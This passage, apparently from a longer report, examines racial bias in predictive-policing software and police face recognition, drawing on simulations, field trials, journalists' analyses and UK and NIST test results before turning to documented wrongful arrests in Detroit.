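Including residents' reports in the data reduces the error in patrol allocation, because people can report a crime in either area regardless of where the officer went that day. With the same Oakland rates and equal weight on reports and discoveries, the formula for this version gives the first area about 60 percent of patrols, which cuts the error from 43 percentage points to 3. Reports cannot remove the feedback loop entirely, as Ensign and colleagues emphasize. They helped less when the researchers simulated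 PredPol's own formula, which still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports in the data.

Ensign and colleagues' correction is to give less weight to crimes that officers discover in areas they patrol more often. Suppose officers patrol A on 90 of 100 days and B on the other 10, and find one crime per visit, so the department has 90 records from A and 10 from B. If it randomly discards 90 percent of A's records and 10 percent of B's, it keeps 9 from each, which correctly shows equal crime in the two areas. It could also keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas, as survey researchers do with groups they interview more often than others. When Ensign and colleagues filtered PredPol's input by discarding records this way, its forecasts varied around the true crime rates instead of moving further and further from them.

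A department can do this without changing the software, but it needs a reliable log of where patrols went. It also needs residents' reports to reflect the real pattern of crime, and there is good reason to doubt that they do.

### When victims report crimes unequally

Victims and witnesses make about 80 percent of crime reports, and police at the scene make about 6 percent, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). For crimes with victims, residents' decisions about what to report may therefore matter more than what patrols find.

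*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues tested the effect of unequal crime reporting. Akpinar's team generated artificial crimes and adjusted the number in each district to match how often its residents had been victims. They then removed some to match how often victims in that district went to the police. Two forecasting models both predicted too few hotspots in the districts where people reported less, whatever the actual level of crime. The simulation had no patrols and therefore no feedback, so unequal reporting can bias crime data even when arrests are left out.

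It is harder to say which racial groups this affects, or how. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites a study of American surveys from 1973 to 2005 in which non-white victims were less likely than white victims to report crimes to the police. But The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) cites a 2019 Justice Department report in which white victims were less likely to report crimes. Reporting can also change quickly. Isaac cites researchers' estimate that minority neighborhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude.

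Software would send fewer patrols to places where people underreport crime. Whether that harms residents depends on whether they see patrols mainly as protection or as a burden. A Black neighborhood could have too many officers looking for drugs and too few responding to burglaries, and a single map of crime risk would not show both problems. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes looking for areas whose reporting differs from that of otherwise similar areas. Such a difference would be a reason to investigate, but it would not show how many crimes are missing from the records.

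### Software against ordinary hot spot maps

Most simulations compare a forecast with an ideal in which patrols match true crime. Semsar and colleagues instead compared PredPol's method with hot spot policing, which police departments actually use and which sends officers wherever recorded crime has been densest. They simulated 300 days in Baltimore under eight combinations of settings, varying the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported any crime. They tested hot spot maps based on the past month and the past year of crime.

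PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap in patrols between Black and white neighborhoods in five settings, and in six when the researchers took crime rates into account. All three methods concentrated patrols more over time. Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol's bias grew faster and might be worse over a longer period, though on one of their measures the one-month hot spot map changed fastest in most settings.

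In some settings, the bias sent more officers to white neighborhoods on average. Which race a feedback loop disadvantages depends on where a city's records are concentrated, not on the mathematics of the loop. Oakland's drug arrests were especially lopsided.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The simulation treated recorded crime in Baltimore as all the crime there was, so any racial bias in the records counted as a real difference in crime. It also assumed that a single officer in a neighborhood would detect half of the crimes there, and that patrols would never deter anyone. Another simulation, by Chapman and colleagues, shows that feedback alone can create hotspots. According to Semsar and colleagues, it applied PredPol's method to crimes scattered at random, and clear hotspots appeared within 48 days. No hotspots formed without the feedback.

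### The Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyzes the main field evidence on race, a randomized trial in Los Angeles. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received a daily map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time, targeting burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Each day a police analyst and PredPol's algorithm each prepared a map, and officers received one of the two at random, without knowing which method had produced it. The comparison covers 249 days with the algorithm's map and 261 with the analyst's.

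Black, Latino and white people made up similar shares of arrests whether or not the algorithm chose the map. If the choice of map had no effect, differences at least this large would arise by chance about 70 percent of the time. Total arrests in each division did not rise on algorithm days. Inside the boxes, arrests were about twice as common under the algorithm, but so was crime, because the algorithm was better at choosing places where crime occurred. Arrests per 100 recorded crimes in the boxes were about the same under both methods in two divisions, and lower under the algorithm in the third (8.5 against 14.9).

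Brantingham and colleagues disclose in the published version that two of the three authors were co-founders and directors of PredPol. Random assignment limits how much this conflict of interest could have affected the result, though the authors still chose what to measure.

The trial is decent evidence that replacing this analyst's map with this algorithm did not add disparity in arrests, but it cannot show that either map was fair. Suppose both maps sent officers mainly to Latino streets, where they arrested people for things they would have ignored elsewhere. If 70 percent of those arrested were Latino under either map, the trial would find no difference. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether arrests were biased under both methods. They also had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. Because they pooled arrests for every kind of offense,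 they could have missed an increase in arrests of one group for minor offenses.

### What patrols do inside the boxes

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2021) compares what happens in a box when officers are told to patrol it with what happens when they aren't. It studies an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used for its daytime forecasts, which changed the boxes officers saw. The software kept calculating the old set of boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes of similar predicted risk before the change, when officers received them, and after it, when they didn't.

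Sending officers to a box reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, which Jabri describes as a drop of nearly 30 percent. Jabri found no sign that the crime moved to neighboring boxes. Recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise, but the evidence for that was weaker.

The patrols' effects on arrests differed by race. In the boxes and the blocks around them, arrests of white people for serious violence fell, while arrests of Black people did not clearly change. Relative to the number of people of each race police would have arrested anyway, the gap between these effects would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. The difference was less certain within the boxes alone. The patrols also seemed to increase arrests of Black people for traffic incidents, with no clear effect on arrests of white or Hispanic people.

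This is the strongest evidence that PredPol patrols can make arrests less equal, but it comes from one place, and Jabri had no direct data on where officers went. Jabri also compared sending officers to a box with sending nobody there. An analyst's map might have had the same effect, because the disparity could come from how officers behave wherever they are told to look for crime. The results are therefore compatible with those from Los Angeles, since directed patrols may affect racial groups differently even if it makes little difference whether a person or a computer draws the map.

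### Why the simulations look worse than the streets

Much of the conflict between the simulations and the Los Angeles trial comes from the choice of crime. Lum and Isaac used drug offenses, which police mostly have to find themselves, while the Los Angeles trial used burglary and theft, which victims usually report. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime (2020)*, on a field experiment in Pittsburgh, likewise argues that reports of the offenses forecast there depend less on police presence. Brantingham and colleagues themselves say that pessimism may be warranted if a department forecasts arrests or offenses that leave officers a lot of discretion.

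Deterrence is another reason. In the Oakland simulation, a patrol always adds to the crime count. But if patrols in North scare off burglars, North's count might fall from 10 burglaries a week to 7 while South's stays at 10. The next forecast will then shift patrols toward South, and the loop corrects itself. Jabri's estimates suggest that real patrols can have either effect. They reduced serious crime, which would steer later forecasts away from a box, but they also increased calls about gunshots, which the software used as an input and which would steer patrols back to the box. The loop would probably have been stronger if traffic incidents had also been an input in that jurisdiction.

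The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop, mainly because officers switched between maps from day to day while working from the same police database. A crime they recorded on an algorithm day could influence the analyst's map the next morning, so any feedback would affect both sides of the comparison. The trial's length was a smaller problem. It ran for 239 days in one division, not much shorter than the year in the Oakland simulation. A better test would keep whole districts on one method for years, with separate records for each. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, compared districts that used forecasts with others that did not. Isaac reports that it found no significant change in property crime, but that result is not evidence about racial bias.

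### Real forecasts in 38 places

Simulations and trials cover a handful of cities, but in 2021 The Markup analyzed 5.9 million forecasts that PredPol had sent to police in 38 American cities and counties from 2018 to early 2021. The technology site Gizmodo had found the forecasts on a server without a password. For each place, reporters compared residents of the most-targeted areas (the top 5 percent of census block groups, which usually have 600 to 3,000 people each) with residents of the whole jurisdiction.

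| | Number of the 38 jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Higher Black or Latino share in the most-targeted areas than overall | 32 |
| Higher Black share in the most-targeted areas | 25 |
| Higher Latino share in the most-targeted areas | 21 |
| Higher white share in the most-targeted areas | 8 |
| Higher low-income share in the most-targeted areas | 27 |

Some places received a very large number of forecasts. In one part of Jacksonville, Texas, with 1,810 residents, the software predicted an assault or a vehicle burglary 12,187 times in under two years, or about 19 times a day. PredPol said the department had set up too many shifts and that this produced duplicate predictions.

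Across whole jurisdictions, the number of forecasts was less closely related to the Black share of an area's population than these examples suggest. The typical correlation was 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In some places that did not follow the trend, many forecasts were for shopping-center parking lots in white, affluent areas.

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said that if some areas received more boxes, it was because people there reported more crime. The Markup's analysis cannot settle whether he was right, because it did not compare the forecasts with the true amount of crime in each area, which nobody knows. It shows a large disparity in where the software recommended patrols, but not how much of that disparity came from real differences in victimization, unequal reporting or earlier policing.

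A study of Indianapolis, led by one of PredPol's founders, had already found something similar. According to The Markup, it estimated that the software would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers had a way to reduce the gap with some loss of accuracy. MacDonald said the company did not adopt it because it would have reduced protection for the neighborhoods where people were most often victims of crime. His reason treats patrols as a benefit rather than a burden, and disagreement on that point also makes underreporting hard to judge.

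Skewed forecasts can make policing more unequal only if officers act on them, and none of this evidence shows what officers did. In arrest data that eleven departments gave The Markup, arrest rates in the predicted places were about the same whether or not the software had made a prediction that day. Los Angeles officers left most of the locations within a minute, according to the police commission's inspector general.

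### How often the forecasts came true

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked the accuracy of forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, the only place that released patrol logs covering a long enough period. The reporters excluded boxes that an officer had visited, because a patrol might have prevented the predicted crime. Of the remaining 23,631 predictions from February to December 2018, fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the right type in the right place and shift.

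The software's predictions were correct 0.6 percent of the time for robbery and aggravated assault, and about 0.1 percent of the time for burglary. It predicted only 34 of the 336 reported crimes of the types it forecast.

Serious crime is so rare in any single block during any single shift that even an excellent forecast would usually be wrong, so the success rates sound worse than they are. In the jurisdiction Jabri studied, PredPol's boxes had about 9 serious crimes per 1,000 boxes per shift, with patrols present. A fair test of the software would compare it with an analyst choosing the same number of boxes, as the Los Angeles trial did. The Markup had no such comparison, but concluded that the software was only slightly better than throwing darts at a map.

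Plainfield's police said they had never really used the software to direct patrols, and that any visits to the areas it flagged were coincidences. If so, the forecasts wasted money but did not change how the police treated anyone. In cities where police do follow the forecasts, poor accuracy would weaken the case for unequal patrols, because residents would put up with extra police attention and get little protection.

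### Lists of people

A forecast about a person is more intrusive than one about a city block. In late 2013, a Chicago police commander unexpectedly visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man, to warn him not to commit any more crimes. McDaniel had no violent criminal record and no recent contact with the police. Lum and Isaac explain that he was one of about 400 people on an early version of the Strategic Subject List, the city's ranking of people at risk of being involved in violence.

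According to The Markup, the *Chicago Sun-Times* obtained the list's data in 2017 and reported that 85 percent of the people with the highest scores were Black men. Some of them had no record of violence. The disparity is stark, but it doesn't show whether the list made more mistakes about Black men than about others. Testing that would require knowing how many of the people of each race with a given score were later involved in a shooting.

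In their 2016 evaluation, Jessica Saunders and colleagues examined whether the list reduced violence. According to Isaac, they found that homicides in Chicago had begun to fall before the police introduced the list in 2013, and that the list did not cause any further fall. They also found that officers rarely used it to protect people at risk of being shot, and often used it instead to find leads in unsolved shootings.

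That use could have created another feedback loop. The later version of the score was based partly on arrests, so if a high score drew police attention to someone and led to a drug arrest, the person's next score could be higher still. The evaluation did not measure this effect, but it does remove the main justification for the list, because a tool that concentrates police attention on young Black men without reducing violence burdens them for no demonstrated benefit.

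The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used a similar list more aggressively. A *Tampa Bay Times* investigation, which The Markup summarizes, found that deputies went to check on listed people more than 12,500 times. At least one in ten people on the list was a minor, and many of those had only one or two prior arrests.

### The argument in Britain

When police in Kent, England, tried PredPol in 2013, they included nuisance offenses in the data. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, whom Isaac quotes, wrote that the boxes PredPol marked on the map were ten times as efficient as random patrols and twice as precise as the force's own intelligence analysis. The software was best at predicting nuisance offenses, which police often record only if an officer sees them, so high accuracy may partly reflect where officers already go.

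Amnesty International UK, a human rights organization, argued in its 2025 report *Automated Racism* that British police software's forecasts about places and people repeat the discrimination in the police records behind them, including stop-and-search records. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which represents senior officers, defended targeted patrols of crime hotspots as a basic part of community policing that deters crime.

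Both could be right, since patrols in the jurisdiction Jabri studied reduced serious crime and also affected arrests of Black and white people differently. Amnesty's argument is most convincing for forecasts that rely on stops, drug arrests or other records that depend on where officers choose to look. It is less convincing for burglary maps based on victims' calls, where unequal reporting is a problem but the runaway feedback loop is probably much weaker.

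## Testing face recognition for racial differences in error

In laboratory tests, many face recognition algorithms have mistaken one person for another far more often in some racial groups than in others. The size of the gap depends on the algorithm, the match threshold and the gallery of photos searched, so a change of settings can make the same software look almost fair or badly biased.

### How software compares two faces

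Face recognition software uses a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on millions of adjustable numbers. The Federation of American Scientists' report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the basic training method. Developers feed the network pairs of photographs and adjust the numbers to raise the similarity score when both show the same person and lower it when they show different people.

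A trained network converts any photograph of a face into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Two photographs of the same person should produce similar lists even if the lighting or camera angle differs, and even if that person was not in the training data.

Real lists usually have hundreds of entries, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the network converts three photographs into (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). A common way to compare two lists is to multiply the entries in the same position and add the results. The first two photographs get a score of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, while the first and third get 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.9, the software reports that the first two show the same person and that the first and third do not.

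NIST explains in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* that each developer has its own scale and that the scores should not be treated as probabilities. A score of 0.96, for example, does not mean a 96 percent chance that the match is right.

### One threshold, different error rates

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software reports as a match. It will differ between groups if the software gives pairs of different people from one group higher similarity scores than such pairs from another.

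Suppose pairs of strangers score 0.3 on average in group A and 0.4 in group B. In both groups the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, so about two-thirds of them are within 0.1 of the average. With a threshold of 0.7, the software wrongly matches about 1 pair in 32,000 in A and 1 in 740 in B. B's false match rate is 43 times as high because very few pairs score near the threshold, so a small rise in the average greatly increases the share that exceed it.

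Raising the threshold to 0.8 cuts both rates sharply, to 1 in 3.5 million for A and 1 in 32,000 for B, but B's rate is now 110 times A's. The ratio between groups can therefore get worse even when these error rates fall for both.

A separate threshold for each group could equalize the rates, but NIST notes that a system normally applies one threshold to everyone because it can't adjust the threshold to who is in the photograph. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) write in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that most academic studies don't account for this. Those studies hold the false positive rate constant and compare how often the software misses true matches, which hides the difference in false positives that people would face in practice.

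### From one comparison to millions

A search of a large gallery gives the software many chances to be wrong. If the false match rate is f and the gallery holds N photographs of other people, the search will return f × N false candidates on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^N.

A realistic value of f comes from test results for live face recognition that a British minister, Lord Hanson (2026), gave in the written answer *Biometrics*. The software raised a false alert for about 1 in 6,000 people when it checked them against a watchlist of 10,000 images, which works out to one false match in every 60 million comparisons. Britain's Police National Database, however, has about 19 million photographs of people in custody.

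| False match rate | Chance of a false match, watchlist of 10,000 | Chance of a false match, gallery of 19 million | Average false candidates, gallery of 19 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 60 million | 0.02% | 27% | 0.3 |
| 1 in 6 million | 0.2% | 96% | 3.2 |

The second row shows an imaginary group whose false match rate is ten times as high. On the watchlist, its members are ten times as likely to trigger a false alert. In the large gallery, they are only three and a half times as likely to get at least one false match, because the chance cannot go above 100 percent. They still get ten times as many false candidates.

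The formula is only a rough guide. It treats every face in the gallery as equally easy to confuse with the searched face, whereas most false candidates share the sex and race of the person searched for. NIST also notes in *FRTE Demographics* that some one-to-many algorithms do more than compare the searched face with each gallery face separately, so researchers have to test those algorithms directly.

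### Gender Shades and the NIST tests

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made bias in face software famous. It tested three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Two of them were wrong about darker-skinned women nearly 35 percent of the time, while all three were almost always right about lighter-skinned men. The study did not test face recognition, which requires telling one person from another rather than sorting a photograph into a category. Its results were good evidence that developers had neglected darker-skinned women, but they could not show how often a police search would return the wrong person.

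Grother and colleagues measured that kind of error by running 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. The mugshot records listed race. For the other photographs, the researchers used country of birth as a stand-in for race, choosing countries with little long-distance immigration.

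False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In the high-quality application photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians and also elevated for African American and Asian people. Women had higher false positive rates than men, and children and the elderly had higher rates than middle-aged adults. False negative rates varied much less, usually by a factor of less than three.

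Some highly accurate algorithms had no detectable racial difference in false positives in one-to-many search. This makes it hard to argue that racial gaps are unavoidable, at least with the kinds of photographs NIST used.

NIST still publishes results as developers submit new algorithms. Its one-to-one demographic table, last updated on March 5, 2025, compares good portraits of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. For each algorithm, NIST sets a threshold that produces 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. It then lists the best and worst rates among 50 groups (five regions by five age bands by two sexes).

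In March 2025, the best-performing system wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites the Federation of American Scientists for this figure. If the rate for the men were one in a million, the rate for the women would be about 1 in 2,800. But the ratio compares the highest and lowest rates among 50 groups that differ in age and sex as well as origin, so the gap due to race alone could be much smaller.

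NIST tests one-to-many search on a gallery of about 728,000 border photographs. Its December 2025 explanation includes examples in which the false positive rate is about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. In another example, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women.

These ratios partly reflect who is in the gallery, which contains more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, but fewer than half as many West African women. Dividing by the number of people in each group reduces the 200-fold gap for East Asian women to roughly 60-fold and raises the 19-fold gap for West African women to roughly 50-fold. The adjustment is crude, but it suggests that a group can look relatively safe in a search mainly because few of its members are in the gallery.

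### The industry's defense

The Security Industry Association, a trade group, argued that people had misread NIST's 2019 report. Its paper *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* emphasized that the most accurate algorithms had "undetectable" demographic differences. It listed six suppliers of these algorithms, including companies that sell to the FBI and to US Customs and Border Protection. It also noted that error rates were low in absolute terms. In one example, the false match rate was 0.1 percent for Black women and 0.01 percent for white men.

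The claim about the best one-to-many algorithms is correct and is a good reason to buy one of them, but it doesn't show that every accurate algorithm is fair. Grother and colleagues expected more accurate algorithms to have smaller gaps because they make fewer errors of every kind. But the Federation of American Scientists found that large gains in accuracy since then have not eliminated the differences, and the 358-fold ratio came from a top-performing system. As the bell-curve example shows, a group's errors can fall sharply while the ratio between groups grows.

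Low false match rates are reassuring for unlocking a phone, which involves a single comparison, but less so for a police search, which involves many. At a false match rate of 0.1 percent, comparing a photograph of a Black woman with photographs of 100,000 other Black women would produce 100 false matches, while the same search among white men, at a rate of 0.01 percent, would produce 10. Police could set a stricter threshold to avoid this, but would then miss more of the people they were looking for.

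The association had a better argument about how detectives use the software. Many investigative searches have no threshold and return a fixed number of the most similar faces, such as 50, for a person to examine. A search for someone who is not in the gallery then returns 50 false candidates, whatever that person's race. NIST's researchers agree that differences in the algorithm's false positive rate are immaterial in such a search, and that the examiner's ability to tell the faces apart matters instead. The argument does not apply to police forces whose software uses a threshold, as it does in Britain.

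### The test of Britain's police database

UK police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The software comes from Cognitec, a commercial supplier. A trained operator examines the faces each search returns, and an investigating officer is supposed to look for other evidence before acting.

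*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test that the Home Office commissioned from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. The researchers used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from a police youth group. The gallery they searched contained about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of men and women. They ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the gallery and 3,914 for volunteers who were not.

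Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery. The racial differences appeared when the researchers applied a threshold and searched for people who were not in the gallery. In this table, a false positive means that such a search returned someone.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women |
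|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

The widely reported false positive rates of 0.04 percent for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people are for a threshold of 0.8. The rate for Black people differed greatly by sex, and almost all of their false positives at that threshold involved women. Asian men had a rate of 5.3 percent, well above that of Black men.

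News reports also said that false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. That ratio is correct at 0.8 but imprecise, because the laboratory ran only about 800 of these searches for white women, and their rate of 0.1 percent amounts to roughly one false match. The ratio was 12 to 1 at 0.75 and 5 to 1 at 0.7. The existence of a racial gap is much more certain than its size, since chance would produce differences like those at 0.8 less than once in a thousand tests.

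The Police National Database is also about 100 times the size of the test gallery and has a different makeup. If it resembles recent arrests in England and Wales, it has about six times as many photographs of Black women as the test gallery and more than 80 times as many of white women. By a rough calculation with the earlier formula, a search at 0.8 for someone who isn't in the database would then return a false candidate about half the time for a Black woman and 8 percent of the time for a white woman. Both rates would be much higher than in the test, but the ratio between them would be much smaller than 100.

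### Who gets listed by mistake

The main risk of a false match in a police search is to people in the gallery, who could become suspects because they resemble the unknown person in the crime-scene photograph. The National Physical Laboratory therefore estimated who would appear as the top candidate if the people police searched for had the same mix of race and sex as those they arrested. The table's first column comes from the arrest numbers the laboratory used.

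| | Share of arrests | Share of false top candidates, no threshold | Share of false top candidates, threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |

Applying the threshold made the shares more unequal, but only 13 percent of these searches then returned anybody. In 1,000 searches for people who were not in the gallery, the number of Black women wrongly ranked first would fall from about 40 to 12, and the number of white men from about 470 to 38. As with some of Kentucky's bail decisions, a change can benefit everyone and still make the remaining harm less equal.

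The laboratory also found that the mix of people police search for can have a larger effect than the algorithm's bias on who gets listed as a candidate. If police search for Black suspects more often, Black people in the gallery will be listed more often, even if the algorithm's error rates are the same for every race.

### The threshold the police rejected

The minister Sarah Jones said in a written answer, *Police* (2026), that the Home Office had the laboratory's initial findings by March 2024 and that ministers learned of the bias that October. The public did not find out until December 2025. The ICO, the data protection regulator, had also only just heard about it, and called the delay disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

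*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by the journalists Wilding and Boffey, describes internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. The council learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches returning a potential match had fallen from 56 percent to 14 percent.

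These figures count any potential match, right or wrong, so the loss may be less severe than it looks. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 eliminated false positives and reduced the share of searches that found the right person by only 7 percentage points. If police searches worked the same way, most of the lost leads would have pointed to the wrong people. But the laboratory tests used clear photographs, and true matches get lower scores when the image is poor. With stills from security cameras, a high threshold might have discarded many correct matches as well.

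The police could have settled the question by tracking how many leads at each threshold produced a confirmed identification. Without that information, the fall from 56 to 14 percent is weak evidence that the higher threshold made the software less useful for solving crimes. It does show that either threshold had a drawback, because a missed match can leave a crime unsolved.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. But in its summary, the Home Office puts the software's success at finding the right person at over 99 percent "at the operational setting used by police". In the laboratory's table, the rate exceeds 99 percent only when the threshold is below about 0.8. If the Home Office's figure comes from the same test, police were using a setting where the racial gaps were substantial. The Home Office described the bias as occurring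 in "a limited set of circumstances", which would be misleading if those circumstances included the setting police ordinarily used.

More recent figures also suggest a permissive threshold. UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 percent returned at least one possible match, according to police inspectors' findings reported by CaraComp. The inspectors may have used a different counting method from the one in the earlier documents, but 74 percent is far above the 14 percent that the higher threshold produced. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

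### The replacement

Britain's police were using an old version of the software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* explains that the tested version, 5.5, used an algorithm called B12, while version 5.9 uses B16. Between the two versions, Cognitec completely replaced the part that finds faces. The company has since submitted a newer algorithm, Cognitec_007, to NIST, and in *Independent Vendor Tests* it describes its technology as among the least biased. That may be true of its current product, but it would not help people in a gallery that police search with an older version.

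A second report by the National Physical Laboratory (2025) covers an algorithm from another supplier, Idemia, for the Home Office's new national face-matching service. The Home Office says its replacement algorithm can run at settings with no statistically significant bias. In February 2026, Hanson told Parliament that the algorithm still had to pass an operational test.

Finding no statistically significant difference is a modest standard. The old Cognitec algorithm also met it for false positives at a threshold of 0.85, where the rate for Black women was 1.2 percent, because there were too few errors to rule out chance. A larger test might have detected the gap. It would be more useful to compare how many correct matches each algorithm finds at a threshold where false positives are rare in every group. If the new algorithm finds substantially more on the images police use, forces will have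 less reason to lower the threshold again.

An earlier test on similar photographs covered an NEC algorithm that London's police use. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* reports no demographic variation in the algorithm's retrospective searches. How reassuring this is depends on the threshold, because Cognitec's software also performed almost equally well for every group when no threshold was set.

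### What causes the gaps

Training data is the most common explanation for differences in false positives. A network learns to tell strangers apart by processing many pairs of them. If few of those pairs are West African women, the network learns less about how to tell them apart and may still give two who are strangers a high similarity score.

The best evidence in NIST's 2019 tests that training data affects error rates came from several algorithms developed in China, which had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, whereas most other algorithms had high ones. East Asian faces are therefore unlikely to be simply harder to distinguish. The likely reason is that Chinese developers had more East Asian faces in their training data, although companies rarely disclose what data they use. Academic developers often use pictures of public figures from the internet. One such collection, MS-Celeb-1M,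 has ten million images of about 100,000 people, and collections of that size are difficult to check or rebalance.

Lighting matters more for false negatives. A camera set for pale skin can underexpose a darker face and lose the detail the software needs, and a camera at the wrong height can distort the faces of very tall or short people. Grother and colleagues found evidence of this by comparing two sets of photographs. In mugshots, which police take with standardized lighting and equipment, African American and white people had the lowest false negative rates. In border photographs, taken quickly and in worse conditions, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. Better photography can apparently remove much of this disadvantage.

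Good image quality does not remove the gap in false positives, which NIST finds even in pristine portraits. In the British test, the researchers photographed all the volunteers under similar conditions and retook out-of-focus pictures, yet the software still had very different false positive rates for Black and white women. Poor images can contribute in some systems, however. When New Zealand's government tested its identity-checking service, the rate of false acceptances varied for Māori and Pasifika people. Officials who reviewed the images thought poor quality was at least part of the reason, according to the Department of Internal Affairs' *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report*.

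Some apparent gaps may come from faulty records. The Security Industry Association pointed out that one of the most accurate algorithms in 2019 had a false match rate of about 1 percent for people from Somalia but 0.07 percent for people from neighboring Ethiopia. It suspected labeling errors or differences in how officials took the photographs. If a database lists one person under two identities, for example, a correct match between the two records will count as a false positive. Such errors could explain an outlier like Somalia, but they are unlikely to explain a pattern that appears across many countries and several sets of photographs.

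Researchers still don't know how much of the remaining difference comes from skin tone, face shape or some other feature. The Federation of American Scientists expects that developers can reduce the gaps in the near term but not eliminate them. Broad racial categories make the problem harder to study because they group together people, such as Black Americans and East Africans, who may differ in the features the software uses.

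The British test did not cover blurred photographs, which are a particular concern for police searches. Inspectors found that some officers had uploaded blurred images or pictures of several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Guardian. Blur tends to lower the score of a true match, which gives police a reason to use a lower threshold. With the laboratory's clear photographs, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 widened the gap in false positives between Black and white women from about 10 percentage points to 57.

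## Police use of face recognition and wrongful arrests

A false match leads to a wrongful arrest only if officers act on it. In the best-documented American cases, detectives searched with a poor image, picked one of the faces the software returned, and arrested that person without checking facts that could have cleared the suspect.

### From image to arrest

Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit suburbs, was the first American publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested after a false face recognition match. Court papers from his later lawsuit describe what happened. In 2018 someone stole watches from a Detroit shop, and police had a still from its security video. The state police ran the still through their software, which returned an old driver's license photograph of Williams. A detective put his picture in a six-photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had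 watched the video but had not seen the theft. She picked Williams. In January 2020 officers handcuffed him in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. The Federation of American Scientists prints the still beside Williams's photograph and notes that people struggle to tell whether the two show the same man.

Porcha Woodruff's 2023 arrest, also in Detroit, followed the same steps. Police investigating a carjacking ran video from a gas station through face recognition software, which returned a 2015 mugshot of Woodruff. The victim then picked her from a line-up that included the mugshot. Police held Woodruff for 11 hours, even though she was eight months pregnant and the woman in the video was not.

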